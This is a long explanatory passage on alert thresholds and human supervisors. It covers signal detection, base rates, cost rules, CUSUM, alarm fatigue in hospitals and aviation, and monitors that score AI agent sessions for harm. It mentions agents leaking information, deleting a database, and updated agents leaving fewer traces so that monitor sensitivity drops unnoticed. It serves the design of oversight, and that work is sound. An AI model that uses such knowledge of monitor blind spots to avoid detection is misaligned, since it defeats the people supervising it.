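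About one case in seven fails, even though the average response under this model takes only 27 seconds. To prevent the damage in 95% of cases, the company would need to extend the available time to 70 seconds or speed up its slowest responses. For 99%, it would need to allow nearly two minutes. Training that makes the quickest responses five seconds faster would lower the average but prevent no extra damage, since those responses are already fast enough.

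Averages also tend to leave out people who never respond. Zhang and colleagues point out that the average takeover times in their 2019 analysis are too short because they exclude drivers who failed to react. They add that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results can't show how much time would be safe. A company can avoid leaving these people out by recording every missing response as slower than any deadline. If three supervisors in a hundred never respond, no amount of extra time will raise the success rate above 97%. Something else has to stop the machine in those cases, which is why international rules for some automated cars require the car to stop itself if the driver has not taken over after about ten seconds.

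It takes many tests to learn much about the slow cases. If 59 responses in a row beat the deadline, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all responses would. If one response misses the deadline, the company needs more tests to reach the same confidence. Testing each member of a team of eight once provides far too few results, but regular drills add more over time. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real emergencies and that a supervisor handles one alert at a time, with no others waiting.

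### Margins for operators in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have formal rules for when a safety plan may rely on a person. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets criteria for how quickly plant operators can be expected to carry out safety actions. If an accident would leave less time than that, designers have to automate the action or change the plant.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (2007), known as NUREG-1852, applies the same approach to fires, when an operator might have to leave the control room, walk to another part of the plant and close a valve by hand. The guide defines an action as feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and as reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under the range of conditions a real fire might bring.

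The plant has to show this by having a crew carry out the action, including finding the equipment and communicating with the control room. A demonstration can't safely reproduce thick smoke or the stress of a real fire, and the crew on duty that day may be quicker than others. The guide therefore calls for extra time beyond what the crew needed. If closing the valve takes 12 minutes in the demonstration and the plant has 15, the action is feasible. But a crew 30% slower would take 15.6 minutes and fail, so a three-minute margin may be too small.

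### The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots responding quickly when it certified the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed it pointing too high. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

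Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it immediately. The US House transportation committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the company had counted on a response within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

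The NTSB examined the assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' responses by making the simulator push the nose down, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause this in flight. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots had to work out which of these problems was real and which checklist to follow while the aircraft kept pushing its nose down.

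The simulator tests timed pilots who faced one clear symptom, so they left out most of the work of figuring out what was wrong. The NTSB found that the crews had not responded as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that Boeing reassess the aircraft's safety, accounting for all the alerts a failure could set off, and change the design, procedures or training wherever pilots could not be expected to respond in time.

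## Setting the alert threshold

Every alert interrupts someone, so an organisation has to decide how much evidence justifies one. Alerting on weak evidence gives the supervisor more time to act, but most of the alerts will be false alarms. Stronger evidence takes longer to collect, and a supervisor who is alerted only once a problem is certain may be too late to prevent the harm.

### Signal detection theory

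Suppose a company runs AI agents and uses a monitor, an automatic detector that scores each agent session for signs of harm. Harmful sessions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. An agent clearing out old files on request may look more suspicious than one quietly copying a password. The company picks a cut-off, and the monitor alerts a supervisor to every session that scores above it. Each session then has one of four outcomes:

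| | Score above the cut-off | Score below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful session | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless session | False alarm | Correct silence |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful sessions that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that do. Lowering the threshold raises both.

This way of analysing decisions is called signal detection theory. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, trace it to 1954 work on radio receivers that had to pick out faint signals from noise. Psychologists soon applied it to human perception.

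Suppose harmless scores in the example follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up to an average of 3.6. A cut-off of 2.33 gives a sensitivity of about 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Raising the cut-off to 3.09 lowers the sensitivity to about 70% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%. The gap of 3.6 between the averages measures how well the monitor separates harmful sessions from harmless ones. Moving the cut-off doesn't change that gap, so reducing false alarms without missing more harmful sessions requires a better monitor.

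Real cases don't always divide neatly into harmful and harmless. US air traffic rules count two aircraft as in conflict if they are within five nautical miles horizontally, but 5.1 miles is hardly safer than 4.9. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore rate how dangerous an event is on a scale from 0 to 1. If an event is 0.8 dangerous and the system responds with a strength of 0.9, it counts as 0.8 of a hit and 0.1 of a false alarm. The simpler yes-or-no version is enough for most of what follows.

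### When harm is rare

The company runs 48,000 agent sessions a day, and 1 in 2,000 is harmful. This share is the base rate, and it means 24 harmful sessions a day. The two cut-offs then give very different workloads:

| | Cut-off 2.33 | Cut-off 3.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| True alerts a day | about 22 | about 17 |
| False alerts a day | about 480 | about 48 |
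| Share of alerts that are true | 4.3% | 26% |
| Alerts an hour | about 21 | under 3 |
| Harmful sessions missed a day | about 2 | about 7 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It is low at the looser setting because the 1% false alarm rate applies to almost 48,000 harmless sessions, while the 90% sensitivity applies to only 24 harmful ones. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the positive predictive value only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% and keeping the sensitivity at 90% would lift it to 31%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, false alarms are also the limiting factor for software that looks for hackers.

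Aviation has an even lower base rate. *Framework for Evaluation of Human-System Issues with ASDE-X*, a white paper on runway warning systems by Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari (2002), puts the rate of runway incursions at US airports at about 5 per million take-offs and landings. It imagines a warning system that misses only 1 in 1,000 potential collisions and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. Per million take-offs and landings, that system would give 1,005 alerts, 5 of them real. If the false alarm rate were cut to 1 in 10,000, it would still give 105 alerts, 5 of them real.

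One remedy is to set the threshold so that, say, eight out of ten alerts are true. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that this can cause too many misses, as it does in the agent example. The cut-off would have to rise to about 3.9. The supervisor would then get about nine true alerts and two false ones a day, but the monitor would miss 15 of the 24 harmful sessions.

Test results can hide how many alerts will be false in real use. If half the sessions in a test set are harmful, 99% of the alerts at the looser setting will be true, compared with 4.3% in the company's real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about F1, a common score that combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are true. Because harm is far more common in benchmarks than in real use, a good F1 score is weak evidence of how a monitor will perform once a company deploys it.

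The paper instead sets the threshold from harmless traffic alone. The company would score a large sample of ordinary sessions and set the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. This fixes the false alarm rate without anyone having to know how common harm is. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly sets a limit on false alarms, then picks the threshold that catches the most harm within that limit. A single limit across all traffic can still leave one group of users with far more than its share of false alarms, so a company may want separate limits for different kinds of work.

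Some monitors can't meet a strict limit on false alarms at any useful threshold. If a monitor scores sessions in whole numbers up to ten and 0.5% of harmless sessions score a ten, its false alarm rate can't go below 0.5%, or about 240 false alerts a day, unless the threshold is set so high that it stops all alerts.

### A cost rule that includes time

A false alarm budget leaves open how large the budget should be. To answer that, the company can compare what an alert costs with what it saves. Checking an alert costs C, whether or not the problem is real. The alert saves a loss of L only if the session is harmful, which has probability p, and an intervention can still work, which has probability q. The average saving is p × q × L, so:

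- alert when p × q × L > C
- equivalently, alert when p > C ÷ (q × L)

The factor q is the share of harmful cases with a positive time margin. Suppose a check costs $25 and a harmful session costs $50,000. If half of all interventions would come in time, the company should alert whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.001. If only one in twenty would, the threshold rises to 0.01.

In the example, a session that scores exactly 2.0 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and one that scores 2.6 has just under a 1 in 100 chance. The company should therefore set its cut-off near 2.0 when q is 0.5 and near 2.6 when q is 0.05.

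Alerts should require more evidence when there is less time to act, because most of them would be wasted even if they were true, and only the likeliest cases are worth a person's attention. At q = 0, no alert is preventive, whatever the evidence. An example is the alert in the Tempe crash, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. Such an alert can only have retrospective value, which must be calculated separately.

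The company can also use the rule to decide when to stop waiting for more evidence. For a session with a 0.002 probability of harm, alerting now, while q is 0.5, saves $50 on average and costs $25, for a net gain of $25. If the company instead waits until it knows for certain whether the session is harmful, q will have fallen to 0.05. It no longer pays for false alarms, but each true alert saves only $2,500 on average, and only two such sessions in a thousand are harmful, so the net gain is about $5 a session. Waiting would beat the early alert only if at least a quarter of interventions still worked by then.

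These calculations treat each alert separately. At a cut-off of 2.0, the monitor would produce about 1,100 alerts a day, or 46 an hour. If they wait in a queue, q falls for all of them, and the rule gives a higher threshold. The $25 also leaves out how people react to a long run of false alarms. Interventions can also cause harm. For example, stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can leave the data unusable. In such cases, q should be the reduction in the chance of loss, which can be negative.

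L is often the hardest number to estimate, especially when the harm is an injury or a death. A rough range still helps, because the threshold changes in proportion. If two estimates of L differ by a factor of ten, so do the thresholds, and the company can check whether both thresholds give a workable number of alerts.

### Adding up evidence over time

Some faults show up only as a run of slightly odd readings, none of which would justify an alert by itself. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a test for such cases, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test. It works like this:

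1. For each new reading, divide its probability if there is a fault by its probability if all is well, and take the logarithm. The result, the log-likelihood ratio, is positive if the reading points towards a fault.
2. Add it to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Send an alert when the total reaches a threshold, h.

Without the reset, a long quiet period would push the total far below zero, and a new fault would take a long time to bring it back up.

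Suppose normal readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the average to 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then the reading minus 0.5. Readings of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.9 take the total to 0, 0.6 and back to 0. Further readings of 1.6, 0.7 and 2.0 raise it to 1.1, 1.3 and 2.8.

Without a fault, the total tends to fall by 0.5 per reading, so it reaches the threshold h only after an unlucky run of readings. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that this drift makes the average time between false alarms grow exponentially with h. That time is at least e^h readings, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). After a fault begins, the total tends to rise by 0.5 per reading, so it takes roughly 2h readings to reach the threshold.

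| Threshold h | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | at least 100 | about 9 |
| 6.9 | at least 1,000 | about 14 |
| 9.2 | at least 10,000 | about 18 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore delays detection by only about 4.6 readings. That is a good trade if a sensor takes a reading every second, but not if it takes one every hour. Subtle faults also take much longer to detect. If the fault raises the average by half a standard deviation, the total climbs a quarter as fast, and the same tenfold reduction adds about 18 readings to the delay.

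Detection delay reduces the time left to intervene. Suppose a monitor takes one reading a minute, the harm becomes irreversible 20 minutes after the fault begins, and the supervisor and the stop command need 8 minutes after the alert. With h at 6.9, stopping the system takes 22 minutes on average from the start of the fault, which is too long. With h at 4.6, it takes 17 minutes, but there is a false alarm perhaps every couple of hours, and slower-than-average detections could still miss the deadline.

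*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the mathematician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no single test has the shortest average delay in detecting a fault for every moment at which the fault might begin. In 1971, Lorden therefore defined the best test as the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case, among tests that meet a fixed minimum average time between false alarms.

Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches this ideal as false alarms become rarer, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that CUSUM is in fact exactly optimal by Lorden's standard. This standard is pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful possible readings before the fault. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes an alternative by Pollak that averages over those readings.

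The guarantee holds only if engineers know how readings behave before and after the fault. They may know this for a worn bearing, but an AI agent can misbehave in ways nobody has seen before. CUSUM also works by adding up a series of readings, so it would have been little use against the single command that deleted PocketOS's database.

### Judging an alert by what happens next

Signal detection theory counts an alert on a real hazard as a hit even if it comes too late to help. James Kuchar, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced a method to correct this in his 1995 doctoral thesis, *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems*. In his method, an alert is successful if the person then escapes the hazard, and unnecessary if the person would have escaped without it.

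To apply the method, engineers simulate an encounter many times, with realistic variation in the sensors, the vehicle and the person's response. They compare the outcomes with and without an alert. They repeat this for earlier and later alerts, and plot the share of successful alerts against the share of unnecessary ones. *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) used such curves to choose thresholds for cars and to compare sensors and escape manoeuvres, such as braking and swerving.

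Jones's MIT thesis, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (2007), gives an example of a car approaching a stopped object at 60 mph. Hard braking stops the car in 3.4 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs an alert about 284 feet from the object, and one who takes 3 seconds needs it about 420 feet away. An alert at 300 feet would count as a hit for both drivers under signal detection theory, but Kuchar's method counts it as a failure for the slower driver, who collides with the object.

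Moving the alert back to 420 feet would save the slower driver but also bother many drivers who had already seen the object and were about to brake. Jones explains how to set the threshold by weighing the harm of a collision against that of an unnecessary alert. If a collision is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary alert, it is worth moving the alert earlier as long as each extra collision avoided brings fewer than 100 extra unnecessary alerts. An alert can also make things worse by distracting a driver in the middle of a manoeuvre, in which case it may be best to give no alert at all.

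The same idea can be built directly into the alert. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, compare three systems for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways:

- The Precision Runway Monitor alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft strays, or is about to stray, into a forbidden strip between the two approach paths.
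- A NASA design, AILS, can alert the pilots when it predicts that one aircraft will come dangerously close to the other.
- An MIT design repeatedly simulates an escape, in which the threatened aircraft turns and climbs, and alerts the pilots when the chance of a collision during that escape reaches 1 in 1,000.

The MIT design delays the alert as long as the escape is still safe, because waiting may show that no alert is needed. It therefore ties the threshold to the point of no return, while the Precision Runway Monitor ties it to abnormal behaviour. Hansman points out in an MIT lecture, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, that the MIT approach gives less control over false alarms. If the escape route is narrow, the system has to alert early even when a collision is unlikely.

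A threshold chosen this way depends on what the person will do after the alert. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance*, tested the same alerting logic with two escape manoeuvres and found that climbing alone was a poor substitute for turning and climbing.

Kuchar's method is only as good as its models, and it takes a long time to correct them from experience. Once pilots react to an alert, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so it is often unclear whether the alert was necessary. Winder and Kuchar note that engineers have sometimes had to estimate false alarm rates from models for this reason. People also don't always respond to alerts as the models assume, so the models should include the time people spend waiting for more information before they act. *The complexity of signal detection* (2008),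 a paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration, examines cases in which air traffic controllers waited in this way or acted independently of an alert.

### Two-stage thresholds

A system with two thresholds can avoid some of the conflict between alerting early and alerting with certainty. At the lower threshold it sends the supervisor a mild notice to look, and at the higher one a warning to act immediately. Under the cost rule, if a notice costs $2.50 of the supervisor's attention and a warning costs $25, the notice is worth sending at a tenth of the probability of harm that would justify the warning.

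Airliners have used this arrangement for decades. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude. The pilots can then look for the other aircraft and talk to air traffic control. If the danger grows, TCAS gives an order such as "climb, climb" 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The planned manoeuvre allows five seconds for the pilot to respond, so the earlier announcement also helps by preparing the pilot to act. According to Hansman, warning systems for high ground work the same way, giving a caution about 45 seconds ahead and an order to pull up at about 22 seconds.

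Jones tested two-stage alerts on 24 drivers in a simulator. A late alert sounded 2.4 seconds before a predicted collision, and some versions of the system added an early visual alert at 5.4 seconds. Drivers who got the early alert tended to respond sooner and more consistently. Those whose early alert also marked the hazard on the screen avoided collisions more effectively than drivers without an early alert.

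The drivers were MIT students, and in about 20 minutes of testing each faced eight hazards and got only two unnecessary alerts. Serious hazards are far rarer in everyday driving, so most early alerts there would be unnecessary. The experiment shows that people can make good use of early alerts that are usually right, but it doesn't show whether they would still do so after months of false ones.

For AI agents, a loose threshold can trigger a review of suspicious actions, while a strict one can stop the agent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports tests of a detector that reads a language model's internal activity to catch an agent that gives in and leaks information. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of the agent's individual calls, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. That rate might be acceptable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but it would be far too high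 if each flag stopped the agent. A stricter threshold, set for whole episodes, flagged only 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but it caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak.

A slower, more thorough monitor can also check the sessions that the first one flags. In the company's example, suppose the second monitor also has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. It would pass on about 19 of the 22 true alerts and only 5 of the 480 false ones, so four out of five alerts would be real. To match that, a single monitor would have to miss 15 harmful sessions a day, compared with about five for the pair.

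The second monitor is likely to misclassify many of the same sessions as the first, especially if both rely on similar AI models. The second check also takes time, which lowers q. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a different compromise for computer networks, using waiting-time policies to determine when to act on a signal. Longer waits use up more of the available time.

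### Why old thresholds stop working

A threshold that works well when a company sets it can fail later if the supervised system changes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, includes a formula for the false alarm rate at a given threshold, but the formula applies only while the system stays in its normal state and that state does not drift.

A small rise in the scores of harmless sessions can greatly increase the number of false alerts. Suppose an update makes the company's agents more active, and harmless sessions now score half a standard deviation higher on average. At a cut-off of 2.33, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 3.4%, and the number of false alerts rises from 480 a day to more than 1,600. At the stricter cut-off of 3.09, false alerts rise almost fivefold, from 48 a day to about 230.

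Supervisors would notice that increase, but they would probably not notice if harmful sessions started to score half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because the updated agents leave fewer traces. At the looser setting, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 78%, and the monitor would miss about five harmful sessions a day instead of two. The only visible sign would be a drop of about three alerts a day out of around 500, which is well within normal variation.

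*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations write down how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, and recalibrate their thresholds at fixed intervals, such as every month or quarter. It also recommends recalibrating after model updates, changes to safety filters and major shifts in how people use the system. Resetting the false alarm rate is fairly easy because a company with 48,000 sessions a day soon has plenty of new harmless sessions to score. Measuring sensitivity again is harder because it requires known examples of harm from the updated system.

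A threshold can also become outdated even if the scores haven't changed. In the earlier example of supervisors who took a median of 20 seconds to stop a runaway machine, 86% of responses met a 45-second deadline. If a new version of the machine works twice as fast, the deadline falls to 22.5 seconds and only about 56% of responses meet it. The monitor would be as accurate as before, but its alerts would prevent less harm unless they came earlier.

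## How false and missed alerts change what supervisors do

Supervisors learn from the alerts they get, so they do not respond to every alert in the same way. A nurse who has just checked fifty false alarms may finish another task before looking at the fifty-first. Changing the alert threshold therefore changes how the supervisor behaves as well as how often the detector sounds, which makes the threshold harder to calculate.

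### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two ways of responding to a warning system. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when an alert sounds. Reliance means acting as if there is no problem when the system is silent. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies with the warning by dealing with the ice when it comes on, and relies on it by not looking for ice while it is off.

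Compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance on how often conditions are safe when there is no alert. False alarms therefore reduce compliance, because the pilot learns that a warning often means nothing, while misses reduce reliance, because the pilot learns that ice can form without a warning.

A pilot who stops complying with ice warnings may ignore a correct one. If the pilot instead stops relying on the system to warn of ice, they keep checking the instruments, which takes attention away from flying but may catch ice that the system misses. Pilots can also rely on the system too much. If it has worked perfectly for years, they may have stopped checking by the time it fails.

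People don't adjust perfectly to the quality of a warning. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students searching for a visual signal kept responding to a warning indicator even when it didn't help them find the signal. The indicator was especially hard to ignore when it was built into the display they were watching.

Later experiments compared aids that gave too many false alarms with aids that missed too many faults. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked where people looked as they flew a simulated drone with an imperfect aid for diagnosing faults. Eye movements help measure reliance because a pilot who distrusts a silent aid will keep glancing at the gauges.

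In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and a set of gauges to monitor, with an aid to warn them of faults. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. This may be because people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to distrust the whole system. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) also found that student pilots complied less with warnings about nearby aircraft as false alerts became more common.

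### Matching responses to the share of true alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how far false alarms reduce compliance. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

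Psychologists call the first pattern probability matching. It works badly when a person can't tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will answer only a quarter of the true ones. Matching is also right less often than a fixed rule. When 75% of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time.

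If a supervisor at the company with 48,000 agent sessions a day matched their response rate to the share of alerts that are true, they would miss most of the harmful sessions flagged. At the looser cut-off, 4.3% of alerts are true, and answering 4.3% of them at random would catch about one of the 22 harmful sessions flagged each day. At the stricter cut-off, 26% are true, and the supervisor would catch four or five of 17.

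This calculation is pessimistic. Bliss and colleagues didn't test alarms that were true less than 25% of the time, and a supervisor who can read what an agent did may be able to pick out the true alerts. But the calculation shows how a more sensitive monitor could prevent less harm.

### The 70% estimate

In a 2007 synthesis of 22 studies, Wickens and Dixon found that people performed better as an aid became more reliable. They put the break-even point at about 70% reliability, below which people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

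Wickens and Colcombe suggest that people may keep depending on an aid even when its reliability falls below about 75%, although they could ignore it and do the task themselves. They may be too busy with other tasks to check the raw information, and a poor aid can seem better than no aid.

The 70% figure is an average across different tasks, so it is a poor guide to any particular one. In a later laboratory test, people still benefited from an alarm system that was only 69% reliable and whose errors were mostly misses. But they had to pay more attention to the gauges and did relatively worse at a second task.

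The 70% figure is also misleading when harm is rare, because reliability in these studies means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly. The company's monitor is 99% reliable at its looser cut-off, even though more than 95% of its alerts are false. A monitor that never alerted would be 99.95% reliable, because only 1 in 2,000 sessions is harmful. A company therefore can't use 70% as the minimum share of its alerts that should be true, or assume that a monitor with reliability above 70% is good enough.

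### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have some of the best evidence on false alarms in everyday work. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

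Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart signal the monitor misread because it was weak in some of the sensor leads, set off 45% of the alarms they checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

Many true alarms didn't call for treatment either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored every such alarm would almost always have been right, but would have missed those 12.

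Some of the alarms could easily have been prevented. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms and did not measure how staff responded to them, but they describe a 2010 death at another hospital. The patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised to frequent alarms.

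Alarms that need no action have remained common in intensive care. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) cites estimates that they made up 72% to 99% of alarms in older studies and up to 94% in recent reviews.

Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, had observers record how often staff in two Israeli intensive care units responded to monitor alarms, counting even a glance at the monitor as a response. Staff responded to 65% of alarms in the children's unit and 64% in the adult unit. After the hospital let nurses set the alarm limits themselves, the rate rose slightly to 69% in the children's unit, which could easily be chance, but fell to 45% in the adult unit. The adult unit's figures may be unreliable, because the paper's abstract gives an unchanged 50%.

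When alarms become more frequent, staff seem to protect their response to the most severe ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with an added delay of less than a second for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. However, the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false, and busy hours may slow staff down for other reasons.

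Better detectors can reduce false alarms. *Reducing False Alarm Rates and Workload in ICUs* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a heart monitor before and after its maker improved how it handled electrical noise. False alarms fell from 72% to 28% of the monitor's rhythm alarms. They also fell from 30% to 16% on an unchanged monitor used on the same patients, so differences between the two groups of patients probably explain some of the improvement. The groups had only 17 and 11 patients, and the study didn't check whether the new version missed more real problems.

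Another option is to wait before sounding an alarm. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have left staff 30 seconds less to help a baby in real trouble.

### Why doctors override prescribing alerts

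Hospital software warns doctors about risky prescriptions, such as a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode these alerts at rates from 49% to 96%.

Many overrides are correct, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show alarm fatigue. A doctor who overrides a prescribing alert may know that the patient has taken the drug safely before, or may have decided that the benefit is worth the risk and arranged extra blood tests. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode 53% of 157,483 prescribing alerts for outpatients. Reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate.

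| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | about 6 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for kidney function | 78% | 12% | about 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but their overrides of kidney alerts were far more likely to be mistakes. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference and might make both types of alert harder to dismiss. For allergy alerts, that would mostly waste doctors' time. The hospital needs a better detector for allergy alerts and a better way to get doctors to act on kidney alerts.

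### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

The "cry-wolf effect" is the tendency to ignore true alerts, or respond to them more slowly, after many false ones. Researchers expected it among air traffic controllers, whose software warns them when two aircraft are about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar data for 495 of these alerts. They found that 45% were false, with rates at individual control centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

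Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they did not respond more slowly, and there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a companion paper by the same team, also found that these centres did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close together.

This is probably partly because controllers don't depend on the alert to know what is happening. They watch the traffic on radar, and often told a pilot to change course before the alert sounded. When an alert sounded, they could check it against the aircraft on the screen. A nurse at the other end of a ward can't check a patient that easily. In keeping with this, controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise.

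The alerts may also come early enough for controllers to check them before acting. Near airports, the software looks 40 seconds ahead. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes a simulation of shorter look-ahead times. An earlier small field study had suggested that 30 or 35 seconds might reduce unnecessary alerts without compromising safety, but these times would give controllers up to ten seconds less to check an alert and respond.

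A false alert can also be informative. If two converging aircraft trigger an alert and one then turns away, the alert was unnecessary, but the controller can see why it sounded. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared this kind of alert with random false alerts in a driving simulator. The random ones reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while unnecessary alerts with an understandable cause did not.

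These findings don't prove why the controllers kept responding, because the study compared existing centres that may have differed in other ways. Even in the worst centre, 42% of alerts were true, but *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African system over 11 months were false. Controllers who correctly ignore half of their alerts may still miss the two true ones among 315.

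### Choosing a threshold when people stop responding

How often supervisors respond to alerts can change which threshold is best. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful cases and the supervisor responds to 90% of its true alerts. Then at most 81% of harmful cases can end in a successful intervention. If false alarms lower the response rate to 40%, the limit falls to 36%. A stricter detector that catches only 70% of harmful cases has a higher limit, 63%, if its alerts are believable enough to keep the response rate at 90%.

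| Detector | Sensitivity | Response to true alerts | Most harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, before alarm fatigue | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Loose, after alarm fatigue | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Strict | 70% | 90% | 63% |

The loose detector is better only if supervisors respond to more than 70% of its true alerts. In the Israeli intensive care units, the response rate never reached 70%, even counting a glance as a response. But those rates covered all the alarms analyzed, and staff may have responded to a larger share of the ones that mattered.

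An organisation has to measure responses to true alerts separately, because a supervisor who answers 40% of all alerts might be answering 40% of the true ones or nearly all of them. The limits in the table also assume that every response comes in time and that nobody spots a problem without an alert. Controllers watching radar often spot problems themselves, but a supervisor can't watch 48,000 agent sessions. A strict detector may alert later, which could cancel out its advantage.

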